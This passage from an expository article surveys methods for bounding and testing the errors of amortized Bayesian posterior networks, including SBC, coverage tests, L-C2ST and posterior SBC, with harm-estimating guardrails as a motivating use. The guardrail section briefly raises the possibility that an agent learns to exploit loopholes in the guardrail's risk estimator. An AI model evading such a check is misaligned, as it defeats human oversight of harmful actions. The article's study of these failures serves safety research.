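# Can the errors of a deployed amortized posterior system be bounded or certified?

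## Why can the error of an amortized posterior not be read off?

An amortized posterior system is a neural network that, after one long training run, returns approximate Bayesian probabilities for any new query in a single pass. Physicists and neuroscientists use such networks to infer the hidden parameters of their simulators, and some AI safety researchers want to use them to estimate the probability that a proposed action will do harm. The assumed model and the data determine one exact answer to each query, but people use the network because computing that answer would take too long. An operator therefore cannot tell from an output of 0.001 whether the exact probability is 0.001 or 0.02.

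### Bayes' rule and what amortization trades

Bayesian inference needs a prior and a likelihood. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity θ before any data arrive. The likelihood p(x | θ) gives the probability of the data x for each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over θ once x is in hand:

p(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(θ) p(x | θ) dθ

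*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a thrown ball. The unknown θ is the angle of the throw, x is the distance the ball travels, and tailwind and measurement error add noise. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one but not one in between, so the posterior has two separate peaks.

The difficulty comes from the denominator of Bayes' rule, the marginal likelihood p(x), also called the evidence. It averages the likelihood over every value of θ that the prior allows, an integral that *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes as generally hard to compute. The classical way to avoid computing it is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the values of θ whose long-run visiting frequencies match the posterior. The walk needs only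 the product p(θ) p(x | θ), but it has to start again for every new observation.

Amortization does that work in advance. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) defines it as an initial setup followed by rapid inference for each new dataset. In a widely used version, neural posterior estimation, a practitioner draws a value of θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get an x, and repeats this thousands of times. Using only these pairs and no exact posterior, the practitioner then trains the network's distribution q(θ | x) to place high density on the θ that produced each x, by minimizing the average of −log q(θ | x).

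Amortization makes inference much faster. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024) reports that one such network draws 50,000 posterior samples in about 0.37 seconds on a single graphics processor, and that evaluating the likelihoods used to correct them takes another 0.19 seconds. The tradeoff is that the network's posterior is an approximation whose quality depends on the training. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) states that accuracy and stability degrade when the process that generates the real data differs from the training conditions.

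### The missing term

The inference gap is the difference between the system's approximate posterior and the exact posterior for the same model and data. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud studied this gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), using image models in which a network infers a hidden code for each picture. A short derivation shows why the gap can't be observed directly.

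Bayes' rule holds at every value of θ, so log p(x) = log p(x, θ) − log p(θ | x), where p(x, θ) stands for prior times likelihood. Subtract and add log q(θ | x) on the right, then average both sides over values of θ drawn from q. The left side does not depend on θ, so the averaging leaves it alone:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, θ) − log q(θ | x)] + E_q[log q(θ | x) − log p(θ | x)]

The first average is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second is the KL divergence from q to p, a measure of how far the approximate distribution lies from the exact one, in units called nats. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. In short:

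log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q to p)

Since the KL term is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), hence its name.

We can estimate the ELBO by sampling from the network if we can evaluate the prior, the likelihood and the density q. We can't compute the KL term the same way, because it contains the exact posterior, which depends on the intractable integral p(x). Both log p(x) and the KL are therefore unknown in the identity log p(x) = ELBO + KL. A low ELBO may come from a poor approximation or from an accurate one for an observation that is improbable under the model, and the ELBO alone can't distinguish the two. Capping the KL would require an upper bound on log p(x), but the easy estimates give only lower bounds. Averaging over more samples from q tightens the lower bound without providing an upper one.

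### A case where the answer is known

Suppose, for example, that the prior on θ is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that there is one observation, x = 2, with noise of variance 1. Because the prior and the noise have the same variance, the exact posterior is N(1, 0.5), centred halfway between 0 and 2 with half that variance. Suppose also that a network returns N(1, 0.25), which has the right centre but half the correct variance, and that harm occurs if θ exceeds 2.5.

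| | Exact posterior | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | N(1, 0.5) | N(1, 0.25) |
| Central 95% credible region | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| Probability of harm (θ > 2.5) | 0.017 | 0.00135 |

A credible region is a set of values to which a posterior assigns a stated probability. The network's "95%" region has a probability of only 83% under the exact posterior. The error in the harm probability is much larger. The threshold of 2.5 lies 2.1 standard deviations above the mean under the exact posterior and 3 under the network's, and because normal tails thin out quickly, the network's harm probability is about 12.6 times too low.

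Because everything here is Gaussian, we can compute the hidden term, log p(x). Averaged over the prior, x follows N(0, 2), so log p(x) is −2.266 at x = 2. The network's ELBO is −2.362. The difference, computed before rounding, is 0.097 nats, which is KL(q to p). In deployment, an operator could not do this subtraction because they would have only the ELBO. A network with no error would also give an ELBO of −2.362 for a slightly different observation, x = 2.094, so the operator could not infer the error from that value alone.

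Even if the operator could learn the gap, a value of 0.097 nats would be misleadingly reassuring. It is small compared with the reported KL divergences that *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) cites, which range from roughly 1 to nearly 500 depending on the model and the approximating family. But the one probability that matters for safety is still wrong by a factor of twelve. This can happen because KL(q to p) weights discrepancies by their probability under q, which is low wherever q wrongly places too little mass.

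In an extreme case, a network could return the exact posterior with everything above 2.5 removed and the rest rescaled. It would put the probability of harm at zero, yet its KL(q to p) would be only 0.017 nats, better than that of N(1, 0.25). Its KL(p to q) would be infinite. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) similarly proves that an approximation's variance can be arbitrarily wrong even when the divergence from the approximation to the posterior is small.

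### What measurement costs

Researchers can measure the gap where they can compute a near-exact reference. Cremer and colleagues found an average inference gap of 2.77 nats for models of handwritten digits, nearly thirty times that of the Gaussian example. The gap was 7.28 nats for pictures of clothing and 52.22 for small colour photographs. They also split each gap into two parts. For the photographs, 14.75 nats came from using a family of distributions too simple to match the posterior. The other 37.47 came from amortization itself, because the network's answer was worse than the best member of the same family for each picture.

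The reported gaps depend on an estimate of log p(x), which took 100 chains, each run through 10,000 intermediate distributions. The estimate is still a lower bound, so the gaps are, if anything, too small. Checking it against an upper bound requires a draw from the exact posterior. For a simulated x, the θ that generated it is such a draw. Real pictures come with no such draw, so a check made on simulated pictures carries over to them only if the two are similar.

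The newest measurement is more encouraging about the typical size of the error. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that predict an outcome for a new row of a table from the rows already filled in. The paper replaced part of a realistic training prior with a small neural network of known form, so that MCMC with 24 chains per task could serve as the reference posterior. The reference still performed slightly better, and the remaining error was largest at table sizes that were rare in training. The paper could not compute a reference for the priors behind production systems.

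Many simulators do not provide a likelihood that anyone can evaluate, so the ELBO cannot be computed either. The training loss is still available, but like the ELBO, it combines the gap with an unknown term. The average of −log q(θ | x) equals the average of KL(p to q) plus the average entropy (spread) of the exact posteriors, which is the unknown term. If the Gaussian network halved the variance at every x, its loss would settle at 1.226, and that figure alone would not show that the best attainable loss is 1.072. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) points out that the loss can rank two networks against each other, but its value is hard to interpret.

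### Three different questions about one answer

People who ask whether such a system is accurate may mean any of three things. The inference gap concerns only one of them, whether the system's answer is close to the exact posterior.

Calibration is a property of many answers together. When a calibrated system assigns a harm probability of 10%, harm follows in about 10% of those cases. Its individual answers can still be poor. Deistler and colleagues note that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior will pass the usual checks of average calibration. In the Gaussian example, such a network would give a harm probability of 0.006 for every observation, although the exact probability at x = 2 is 0.017.

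Even an exact posterior can be wrong about the world, because Bayes' rule takes the prior and likelihood as given. If real values of θ varied with variance 4 instead of 1, the correct probability of harm at x = 2 would be 0.157, about nine times the "exact" 0.017. This is misspecification, in which the assumed model or prior cannot produce the process behind the real data, and a perfect measurement of the inference gap would not reveal it.

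*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. The paper distinguishes Q, the network's answer, from P_n, the exact posterior given the dataset, and P*, the true process that generates the data. Its safety argument is relative to P_n, and it leaves open whether P_n itself reflects the relevant hazards.

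Hülskamp and colleagues similarly split a deployed network's excess prediction error into amortization error, prior error and context error. Context error comes from limited data, and even exact Bayesian inference would have it. Pretraining controls only the amortization error.

### Kinds of assurance

Many assurances about the inference gap cover only its average over queries. A mean gap of 0.01 nats over a thousand queries is compatible with 999 perfect answers and one that is off by 10 nats. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. Dax and colleagues treat the question as having no universal answer, because high accuracy on most observations and poor accuracy on a few may be better or worse than moderate accuracy on all of them.

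The accuracy guarantee for the predictor Q applies on average across queries. If training brings Q towards P_n, overconfident answers become rare among deployment queries. Bengio and colleagues say that after any finite amount of training, Q may still be overconfident on some queries. Someone about to act on a particular answer would want a guarantee for that query, which the average does not provide.

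A calibration test can detect that an amortized posterior is wrong, but it does not measure the size of the error. Delaunoy trained several methods on the same 10,000 simulations of a falling feather to infer the strength of gravity and the drag on the feather. A standard calibration test decisively rejected neural posterior estimation (p = 0.000033) but did not reject neural ratio estimation (p = 0.22). Yet neural posterior estimation was closer to the exact posterior by average log density (1.55 against 0.897, where higher is better). The p-value measures the evidence that some error exists, which grows with the number of test cases, and a failure to reject puts no limit on the error. According to Dax and colleagues, almost all existing validation methods check conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for accurate inference.

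A certificate is a computable statement that, under stated assumptions, limits the error of an answer. An example is "if the model is right, the exact harm probability for this query is at most 0.03". This certificate is one-sided because it gives only an upper bound on the probability. A two-sided certificate would also give a lower bound.

A guardrail needs only a one-sided error bound, because underestimates of the probability of harm are the errors that let harmful actions through. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action at run time when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior gives 1.7%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold should block the action, but the network gives 0.135% and the action goes ahead. If the network had erred in the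 other direction and returned N(1, 1), its estimate would have been 6.7% and the guardrail would have correctly blocked the action. Overestimates can also block harmless actions, in which case the user loses whatever the action would have achieved.

Delaunoy argues for the same asymmetry from the philosophy of science. An overconfident posterior, one that is too narrow, is more dangerous because it can lead a researcher to rule out a true hypothesis, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out a false one. Overconfidence is also common enough to worry about. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, found that every algorithm they benchmarked could produce it.

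The 2024 guardrail paper raises the possibility that the agent proposing the actions learns to find loopholes in the guardrail's risk estimator. The estimator would then receive a disproportionate share of queries on which it underestimates risk, so good average accuracy would give little assurance about its accuracy in deployment.

An upper bound of 1 on the probability of harm is always valid, but a guardrail that relied on it would block every action. A one-sided certificate is useful only if its bound also falls below the threshold for most safe actions. The same paper lists controlling this overcaution as an open problem.

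## What does good calibration on average prove about one answer?

Nobody can compare a deployed network's answer with the exact posterior, but anyone with the simulator can generate test cases whose true parameter is known. One case proves little, because even an exact 95% region misses the true parameter one time in twenty. Checking how often the network's regions contain the true parameter over thousands of cases is a sensitive test of the system as a whole, but a much weaker test of any particular answer.

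### Ranking the true value

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the standard procedure, usually shortened to SBC:

1. Draw a parameter θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ* to produce data x.
3. Draw L samples from the network's posterior for x.
4. Count how many of the samples lie below θ*. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
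5. Repeat for many fresh draws of θ*, and test whether all ranks occur equally often.

The test works because drawing θ* from the prior and then x from the simulator gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing x first and then θ* from the exact posterior for x. So θ* is itself a draw from the exact posterior. If the network's samples come from that posterior too, θ* is equally likely to land in any of the L + 1 positions among them. When θ has several components, the tester first picks a test quantity, a function that turns each θ into a single number, and ranks those numbers.

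The shape of the rank histogram indicates the kind of error. Posteriors that are too narrow on average give a ∪ shape, because the truth falls in their tails too often. Posteriors that are too wide give a ∩ shape, and a consistent bias tilts the histogram. Suppose the network in the Gaussian example outputs half the correct variance at every x, and we sort 1,000 ranks into 50 bins. A correct system would put about 20 ranks in each bin. This one would put about 73 in each of the two outermost bins and about 14 in each of the middle ones, so SBC would easily detect the error.

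The true values have to come from the prior because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not at any single parameter value. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior's 95% region contains the true θ in 99.4% of simulated datasets when θ is 0, but in only 61% when θ is 2.5, the harm threshold. The inference is correct in both cases. Coverage is lower at 2.5 because the prior gives values near it low probability, so the posterior moves there only when the data are strong.

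### Coverage of whole regions

A second family of tests checks credible regions directly. For each simulated case, the tester builds the smallest region to which the network assigns, say, 95% probability, and records whether θ* lies inside. The share of cases in which it does is called the expected coverage, or marginal coverage. If it is below 95%, the system is overconfident at that level. The Gaussian network's coverage would be 83%. Delaunoy shows that this test is a special case of SBC, with the network's own density at θ as the test quantity.

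The two tests miss different errors. SBC usually ranks one parameter at a time, so, as Deistler and colleagues note, it can pass a network that gets each parameter right but the correlations between them wrong. Expected coverage tests all parameters jointly, but it can't show which one is wrong. According to Dax and colleagues, it is also less sensitive to errors in the posterior's location than to errors in its width.

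Expected coverage also depends on the scale used for the parameter. In one of Delaunoy's examples, the smallest 95% region for θ runs from −1.95 to 1.95. Those endpoints become 0.14 and 7.02 on the exp(θ) scale, but the smallest 95% region computed directly for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23. A system can therefore look conservative on one scale and overconfident on another.

Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP) do not require evaluating the network's density, which many newer generative models do not readily provide. The tester picks a reference point in parameter space, measures its distance to θ*, and counts how many posterior samples are closer to the reference point than θ* is. With an exact posterior, these counts are also uniform. The method handles many parameters at once because distance reduces them to one number.

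### A system that ignores the data

A network that always returns the prior passes these tests. In SBC, θ* is drawn from the prior, and so are the network's L samples. All L + 1 values are independent draws from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is exactly uniform. The network's 95% regions also contain the truth exactly 95% of the time. More test cases would not expose the problem, because there is no deviation to find.

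In the Gaussian example, its fixed harm probability is wrong in both directions:

| Observation x | Exact probability of harm | Network that returns the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0062 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.0062 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.0062 |

The network's probability is about 30 times too high at x = 0 and nearly 40 times too low at x = 4. The exact probabilities also average 0.0062 over simulated observations, so the errors cancel. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would never block anything.

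Dax and colleagues write that such a network would pass any joint calibration test. That is true as long as the test quantity depends on θ alone, but a quantity that also depends on the observed x can expose the network (*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation: The Choice of Test Quantities Shapes Sensitivity*, 2022). One such quantity is the distance between θ and x. Under the exact posterior, the true value is closer to x than a posterior sample is in half of all cases. When the samples come from the prior instead, the true value is closer in 70% of cases, because it generated x and the samples are independent of x. A hundred cases would normally be enough to detect this difference.

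Delaunoy reports a result by Lemos and colleagues, who invented TARP, that the posterior is exact if the counts are uniform in the limit of infinitely many cases. This guarantee requires reference points that vary with the observation x, because the network that returns the prior also passes the test when those points are chosen without regard to x.

### Errors that offset each other

A better test quantity rules out the crudest counterexample, but errors can also cancel in a network that uses the data. Suppose a network returns N(x/2, 0.25) when x is at least 2, which happens in 7.9% of simulated cases, and N(x/2, 0.55) otherwise. The correct variance is 0.5 throughout. The network's 95% regions contain the truth 83% of the time in the first group and 96% of the time in the second, averaging 95%. At every other level, its average coverage is within one percentage point of the target. A test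 with 1,000 cases has a standard error of 1.6 points at the 50% level, so the network would very probably pass. Yet at x = 2 it returns N(1, 0.25), which makes the harm probability 12.6 times too low.

A tester who examined the cases with x ≥ 2 separately would find the fault. About 79 of the 1,000 cases would fall there, and the regions would miss about 13 of their true values instead of 4. But the tester would have to know to separate those cases. When x is a time series with thousands of points, there are far too many ways to divide the cases to check them all, and a division fine enough to isolate one observation leaves almost no cases to count.

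Rare failures are even harder to find, whatever the test quantity. If a network is exact except on one query in 10,000, its errors can change at most one rank in 10,000 on average. A test with 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no affected query. Talts and colleagues state that SBC does not guarantee that the posterior will cover the truth for any single observation.

Good average coverage limits how many answers can be badly wrong. If a system's 95% regions miss the truth 5% of the time overall, then at most one query in ten can have a region that misses with probability one half or more, because a larger share would push the average above 5%. This limit applies to queries that arise in the same way as the test cases, and it does not show which answers are badly wrong. It is also a limit on errors in regions, whereas a guardrail uses the probability of an event that may lie entirely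 outside them.

Checking harm probabilities directly takes more data, because harm is rare in the simulations. Among 1,000 cases from the Gaussian example, θ exceeds 2.5 in about six, while the network that halves the variance everywhere would predict about two. That difference could be chance. With 10,000 cases, the counts would be about 62 and 20, which is conclusive evidence that the network underestimates harm on average, but doesn't establish the error in any one answer.

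### The record of overconfidence

Tests of average calibration have still found many problems. Hermans and colleagues measured expected coverage on seven simulators, including models of epidemics, particle collisions, stellar streams and gravitational waves, and found that every method they benchmarked could be overconfident. They trained the amortized methods on budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, with five networks per budget, and tested them on at least 5,000 unseen cases. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations, but a large budget did not guarantee conservative answers.

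Amortized methods tended to be more conservative than methods that fit a posterior to one observation at a time. They also took much less computation to test, because an amortized network can process thousands of test queries without retraining, while the other methods had to repeat their whole procedure for each of 300 observations. Evaluating a method on the common benchmarks took about 200 processor-days if it was amortized and 2,800 if it was not. Testing a non-amortized method also assessed only the training procedure, whereas testing an amortized one assessed the network that would be deployed.

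These results date from 2021 and come from problems with at most three inferred parameters. They show that overconfidence was widespread among the methods of the time, but they don't give a failure rate for current systems. The researchers expected similar or worse behaviour with more parameters but could not test this, because the computation needed for the regions grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

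In later experiments, Delaunoy summarizes coverage at all levels in one number, the signed area between the coverage curve and the ideal diagonal. Zero means the network is calibrated on average, and a negative value means it is overconfident. The network that halves the variance everywhere would score −0.108. A network that returns the prior would score zero, so Delaunoy also reports the average log density that each method assigns to the true parameters.

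On four benchmarks, standard networks were still overconfident when simulations were scarce. Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the network's weights, did much better. With as few as about ten training simulations, their scores were positive or only slightly negative. Delaunoy stresses that this improvement is empirical and has no theoretical guarantee.

When simulations are scarce, both the network and the test of its calibration become less reliable. In a cosmology problem, Delaunoy had 2,000 simulations from a collection that took over 35 million processor-hours to produce, and kept 200 of them for testing. An ordinary network could be overconfident when trained on small subsets of the rest. But with 200 test cases, the standard error of measured coverage is 3.5 percentage points at the 50% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate error. Deistler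 and colleagues say reliable results usually require between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations.

When simulations take little compute, there is little reason to skip these tests. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can run them on a trained network with almost no extra computation, and Delaunoy notes that many applied papers now report expected coverage. Dax and colleagues still call the lack of universal validation techniques the field's most important open challenge. Delaunoy argues that conservativeness should ideally hold for the particular observation being analyzed, but doubts that this can realistically be guaranteed. Most current methods that aim for such a guarantee train a second model to evaluate or correct the first, and the second model introduces its own approximation errors.

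## Can a test show that the posterior is wrong for this observation?

A test can show this, but little data is available at any single observation. When x is continuous, the simulator almost never produces the same x twice, so there is at most one true parameter to compare with the network's posterior at any given x. The local coverage test and L-C2ST, a classifier test, therefore use simulated cases with similar observations. Posterior SBC instead simulates new data from the network's posterior. All three can expose an error at a single observation, but passing them doesn't bound the size of an undetected error.

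### Regressing coverage on the observation

Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, introduced the local coverage test. For a single parameter, it uses the fraction u of the network's posterior that lies below the true value, a continuous version of the SBC rank. They prove that the network's posterior at x is exact if and only if u is uniformly distributed among cases with that x. In other words, u must fall below α with probability α, for every α between 0 and 1. The test estimates those probabilities as functions of x:

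1. Compute u for each case in a held-out calibration set.
2. For each α on a grid, record a 1 if u is below α and a 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this 0 or 1 from x. Its prediction r_α(x) estimates how often the true value falls below the network's α-quantile, given x.
4. At the observation of interest, x_o, compute T(x_o), the average of (r_α(x_o) − α)² over the grid.
5. Replace every u with a uniform random number, refit the regression and recompute T, many times over. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed the original T.

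In the Gaussian example, the true value at x = 2 falls below the network's 5% quantile 12.2% of the time. For α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, a perfect regression would give T = 0.0037 instead of 0. The test can also catch the network that always returns the prior, because at x = 2 the true value falls below that network's median only 7.9% of the time. Plotting r_α(x_o) against α shows whether the posterior is shifted, too narrow or too wide.

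The previous section described a network that returns half the correct variance when x is at least 2 and slightly too much otherwise, so that its average coverage looks right. The regression also saves a tester from having to guess that x = 2 is the dividing line, but it still has to pool cases over some range of x, and the choice of range matters. Of 1,000 simulated cases, about 19 have x between 2 and 2.2. A test that counts how often the network's 95% regions miss the truth in those 19 cases, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, would overlook the halved variance about 61% of the time. Pooling all cases with x between 1 and 3 gives about 223, but most of them come from the side where the variance is slightly too large. The apparent miss rate is then 7.5%, although the true rate just above x = 2 is 17%. With 10,000 simulated cases, about 187 would fall in the narrow range, and the test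 would almost always find the fault.

Zhao and colleagues found that the power of their test, the probability that it detects a real error, depends on the accuracy of the regression. They therefore recommend choosing the regression method with the smallest error on validation data. They also recommend running a global version first, which averages T over all the test cases, and testing individual observations only if the global version rejects. Testing many observations will produce some rejections by chance, so they advise a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections.

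### Training a classifier to find the difference

With samples from the exact posterior at x_o, a tester could train a classifier to distinguish them from the network's samples. If even the best possible classifier did no better than chance, the two distributions would be the same. This is the classifier two-sample test, or C2ST. It needs a reference posterior. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, replace the reference samples with simulated pairs:

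1. For each held-out pair (θ*, x), draw one sample θ' from the network's posterior for the same x.
2. Label (θ*, x) as 1 and (θ', x) as 0, and train a classifier whose output d(θ, x) is the probability of label 1.
3. Draw N fresh samples θ_1, …, θ_N from the network's posterior at x_o and compute t(x_o) = (1/N) Σ (d(θ_i, x_o) − 1/2)².
4. Shuffle the labels at random, retrain the classifier and recompute t, many times over. The p-value is the share of these values at least as large as the original.

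Both classes contain the same observations, so the distribution of x cancels. The best possible classifier outputs d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / (p(θ | x) + q(θ | x)), where p is the exact posterior and q is the network's. At x_o, this is the same function the classifier would have learned from the reference samples.

The statistic in step 3 uses samples from only one class, because samples from the exact posterior at x_o are unavailable. A theorem in the paper shows that one class can be enough. With the best possible classifier, the limit of t(x_o) as N goes to infinity is zero if and only if the network's posterior at x_o is exact. This limit is the average of (d − 1/2)² over q, which is zero only if d = 1/2 wherever q has mass. There p and q must be equal, and since q integrates to 1 over that region, p does too and has no mass elsewhere. The square is essential, because when Linhart and colleagues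 used the classifier's accuracy on the network's samples instead, the test failed to detect some differences in width between two normal distributions.

In the Gaussian example, the best classifier gives t = 0.0072 at x = 2, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The statistic is much less sensitive to missing tails. One network in the first section returns the exact posterior with everything above 2.5 removed, which makes its density below that point only 1.7% too high. Its t is about 0.00002, nearly 400 times smaller than for N(1, 0.25). The theorem still holds, because 0.00002 is not zero, but a classifier trained on finite data would be unlikely to detect such a small difference.

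A variant applies to normalizing flows, which are networks that produce samples by passing Gaussian noise through an invertible function that depends on x. If the posterior is exact, running the function backwards on the true parameters should give standard Gaussian noise. In the Gaussian example, it would give noise of variance 2. The classifier compares these values with fresh standard Gaussian noise. The classifiers for the null distribution don't depend on the network under test, so they need training only once.

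### How often L-C2ST finds real errors

Linhart and colleagues compared these tests on problems with a reference posterior, so they could also run the ordinary C2ST. One problem, Two Moons, has two parameters and a posterior with two crescent-shaped peaks. Another, SLCP, has five parameters, eight observed values and four peaks. They used ten observations per problem and 50 test runs at a 5% significance level. All the tests had a false alarm rate of about 5% when the posterior was exact.

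They then tested deliberately undertrained networks, fitted to 1,000 simulations. On Two Moons, the flow variant of L-C2ST reached full power with 2,000 calibration cases, while the ordinary C2ST and a multi-parameter version of the local coverage test both needed 5,000. On SLCP, both versions of L-C2ST reached full power, but the multi-parameter coverage test never did. With 10,000 calibration cases on SLCP, the classifier tests took 4 to 44 seconds to compute the statistic, while the coverage test took 530 to 957 seconds.

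L-C2ST rejected the approximate posteriors less often as training data increased, even though they still contained errors that led the ordinary C2ST to reject them at least 90% of the time at every training size. Across six benchmark problems, the researchers also checked whether the L-C2ST statistic was larger at the observations where the ordinary C2ST found larger discrepancies. The correlation was statistically significant on all six problems for networks trained on 100 simulations, but on only one for networks trained on 100,000, or two with the flow variant. L-C2ST is therefore least informative about which answers are worst when the network is good overall, as an operator would hope it is at deployment.

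The method was more useful for a neuroscience model with four parameters that generates signals resembling brain recordings, each with 1,024 time points. The researchers trained a network on 50,000 simulations and kept 10,000 for testing. SBC on each parameter found nothing wrong. A test of joint coverage found an error on average but could not show where it occurred. The researchers also applied L-C2ST to nine observations simulated by varying only one parameter, the gain, and found that the mismatch grew towards both ends of the prior's range. At a gain of 10, the classifier's output also indicated that the network overestimated two parameters, underestimated the gain, and returned a posterior that was too wide.

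A rejection can also be a false alarm. Shuffling the labels simulates a network that is exact at every observation, but the tester only wants to know about x_o. If the network is exact at x_o but wrong nearby, a classifier that varies smoothly with x can carry the error over to x_o. Linhart and colleagues suspect a similar problem on one benchmark, where L-C2ST tended to give larger values than the ordinary C2ST. They suggest that the classifier had overfitted to the observations with bad posteriors.

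### Making do with a weak classifier

A classifier test can pass because the posterior is accurate or because the classifier was too poor to find the difference. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Conformal C2ST*, reduce this ambiguity by using only the order of the classifier's scores. They draw one pair from the network and m fresh pairs from the simulator, then rank the network pair's score among the others. If the network is exact everywhere, all m + 1 pairs come from the same distribution and every rank is equally likely, however bad the classifier. They repeat this for many network pairs and check whether the ranks are uniform. The false-alarm rate is therefore correct with any finite number of samples.

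Power still depends on the classifier, but less than before. A classifier biased towards one label can fail the ordinary test, which counts correct answers, and still rank the pairs well. Bansal and colleagues prove that, when m is large and near-ties are not too common, a root-mean-square error of ε in the classifier's estimate of the ratio p/q moves the average rank (scaled from 0 to 1) towards its value under an exact network by at most the order of ε^(2/3).

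They tested the method on a gravitational lensing problem where the unknown is a 256-pixel galaxy image. They mixed an exact posterior sampler with a biased one in varying proportions, and separately weakened the classifier by mixing its trained weights with random ones. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which each test rejected, with m = 50 for the conformal test.

| Sampler and classifier | Ordinary C2ST | Conformal C2ST | SBC |
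|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampler | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 60% biased | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| 70% biased | 76% | 98% | 6% |
| Fully biased | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Fully biased, classifier weights 80% random | 40% | 86% | not applicable |
| Fully biased, classifier weights 95% random | 6% | 2% | not applicable |

The test fails when the scores carry almost no information about the difference. In the last row, it rejects a fully biased sampler no more often than an exact one. A variant that reuses one set of simulated pairs did somewhat better, rejecting the biased sampler 16% of the time.

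Conformal C2ST is also a global test, so it can show that the network is wrong somewhere but not where. Its guarantee relies on simulated pairs from across the whole range of x, and an equivalent test at x_o would need many draws from the exact posterior there. Bansal and colleagues advise pairing it with a local diagnostic, but the exact false-alarm rate would not apply to the diagnostic's results.

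### Simulating from the network's own answer

Posterior SBC, which Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Posterior SBC*, relies on a consistency property of Bayes' rule. Today's posterior can serve as tomorrow's prior, so the SBC argument still works if the tester draws parameters from the posterior for x_o instead of the original prior:

1. Draw θ' from the network's posterior for x_o.
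2. Run the simulator at θ' to produce new data y.
3. Give the network x_o and y together, and draw samples from this augmented posterior.
4. Find the rank of θ' among those samples.
5. Repeat, and check whether the ranks are uniform.

The network has to accept datasets of different sizes, because the augmented dataset is usually twice as large as the original. For an amortized network that can do this, the whole check takes seconds.

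Suppose the network in the Gaussian example halves the correct variance however many observations it receives. At x = 2, it returns N(1, 0.25), and after a new observation y it returns N((2 + y)/3, 1/6). The 95% regions computed after y would then contain θ' 91% of the time. In 500 repetitions, about 45 regions would miss θ' instead of 25, which is enough to reveal the error. An ordinary coverage test would find a larger deviation, with 83% coverage. The deviation is smaller here because θ' itself comes from a distribution that is too narrow.

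Säilynoja and colleagues applied the method in three case studies, the first two using MCMC:

- **Grouped data.** The model had 50 groups of five observations, which the researchers coded in two mathematically equivalent ways. SBC over the prior found no problem with either version in 500 repetitions. Posterior SBC, also with 500, showed that each version failed on one of two simulated datasets and that the other version was the better choice there.
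- **Hares and lynxes.** For a predator-prey model, SBC over the prior indicated a problem, but posterior SBC found none for the historical fur-trade data. The failures came from parameter combinations that the data had ruled out. Posterior SBC was also faster, completing 500 repetitions in 2.5 hours, while the prior version took 6.5 hours for 250.
- **Human decisions.** The researchers trained amortized networks for two models that combine people's choices and reaction times with brain recordings. Both networks passed SBC over the prior, at the original and the doubled dataset size. The researchers then ran posterior SBC on two real datasets. The first network showed minor problems on one dataset and none on the other. The second was badly miscalibrated on both for one parameter, the average time a person takes to encode what they see.

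The decision study is closest to deployment, because it used real data and found a serious fault in an amortized network that the average check had missed. The check that found the fault does not identify its cause, which could be insufficient training or real data unlike the simulations. The case studies use bands that should produce a false alarm in 5% of checks of a single quantity, but as individual demonstrations, they do not estimate how often the method would miss an error of a given size.

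### An error that posterior SBC cannot find

Posterior SBC starts with draws from the posterior it is testing. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because a biased posterior is very unlikely to remain consistent as more data arrive. That is plausible for many numerical failures, but some errors leave the posterior perfectly consistent.

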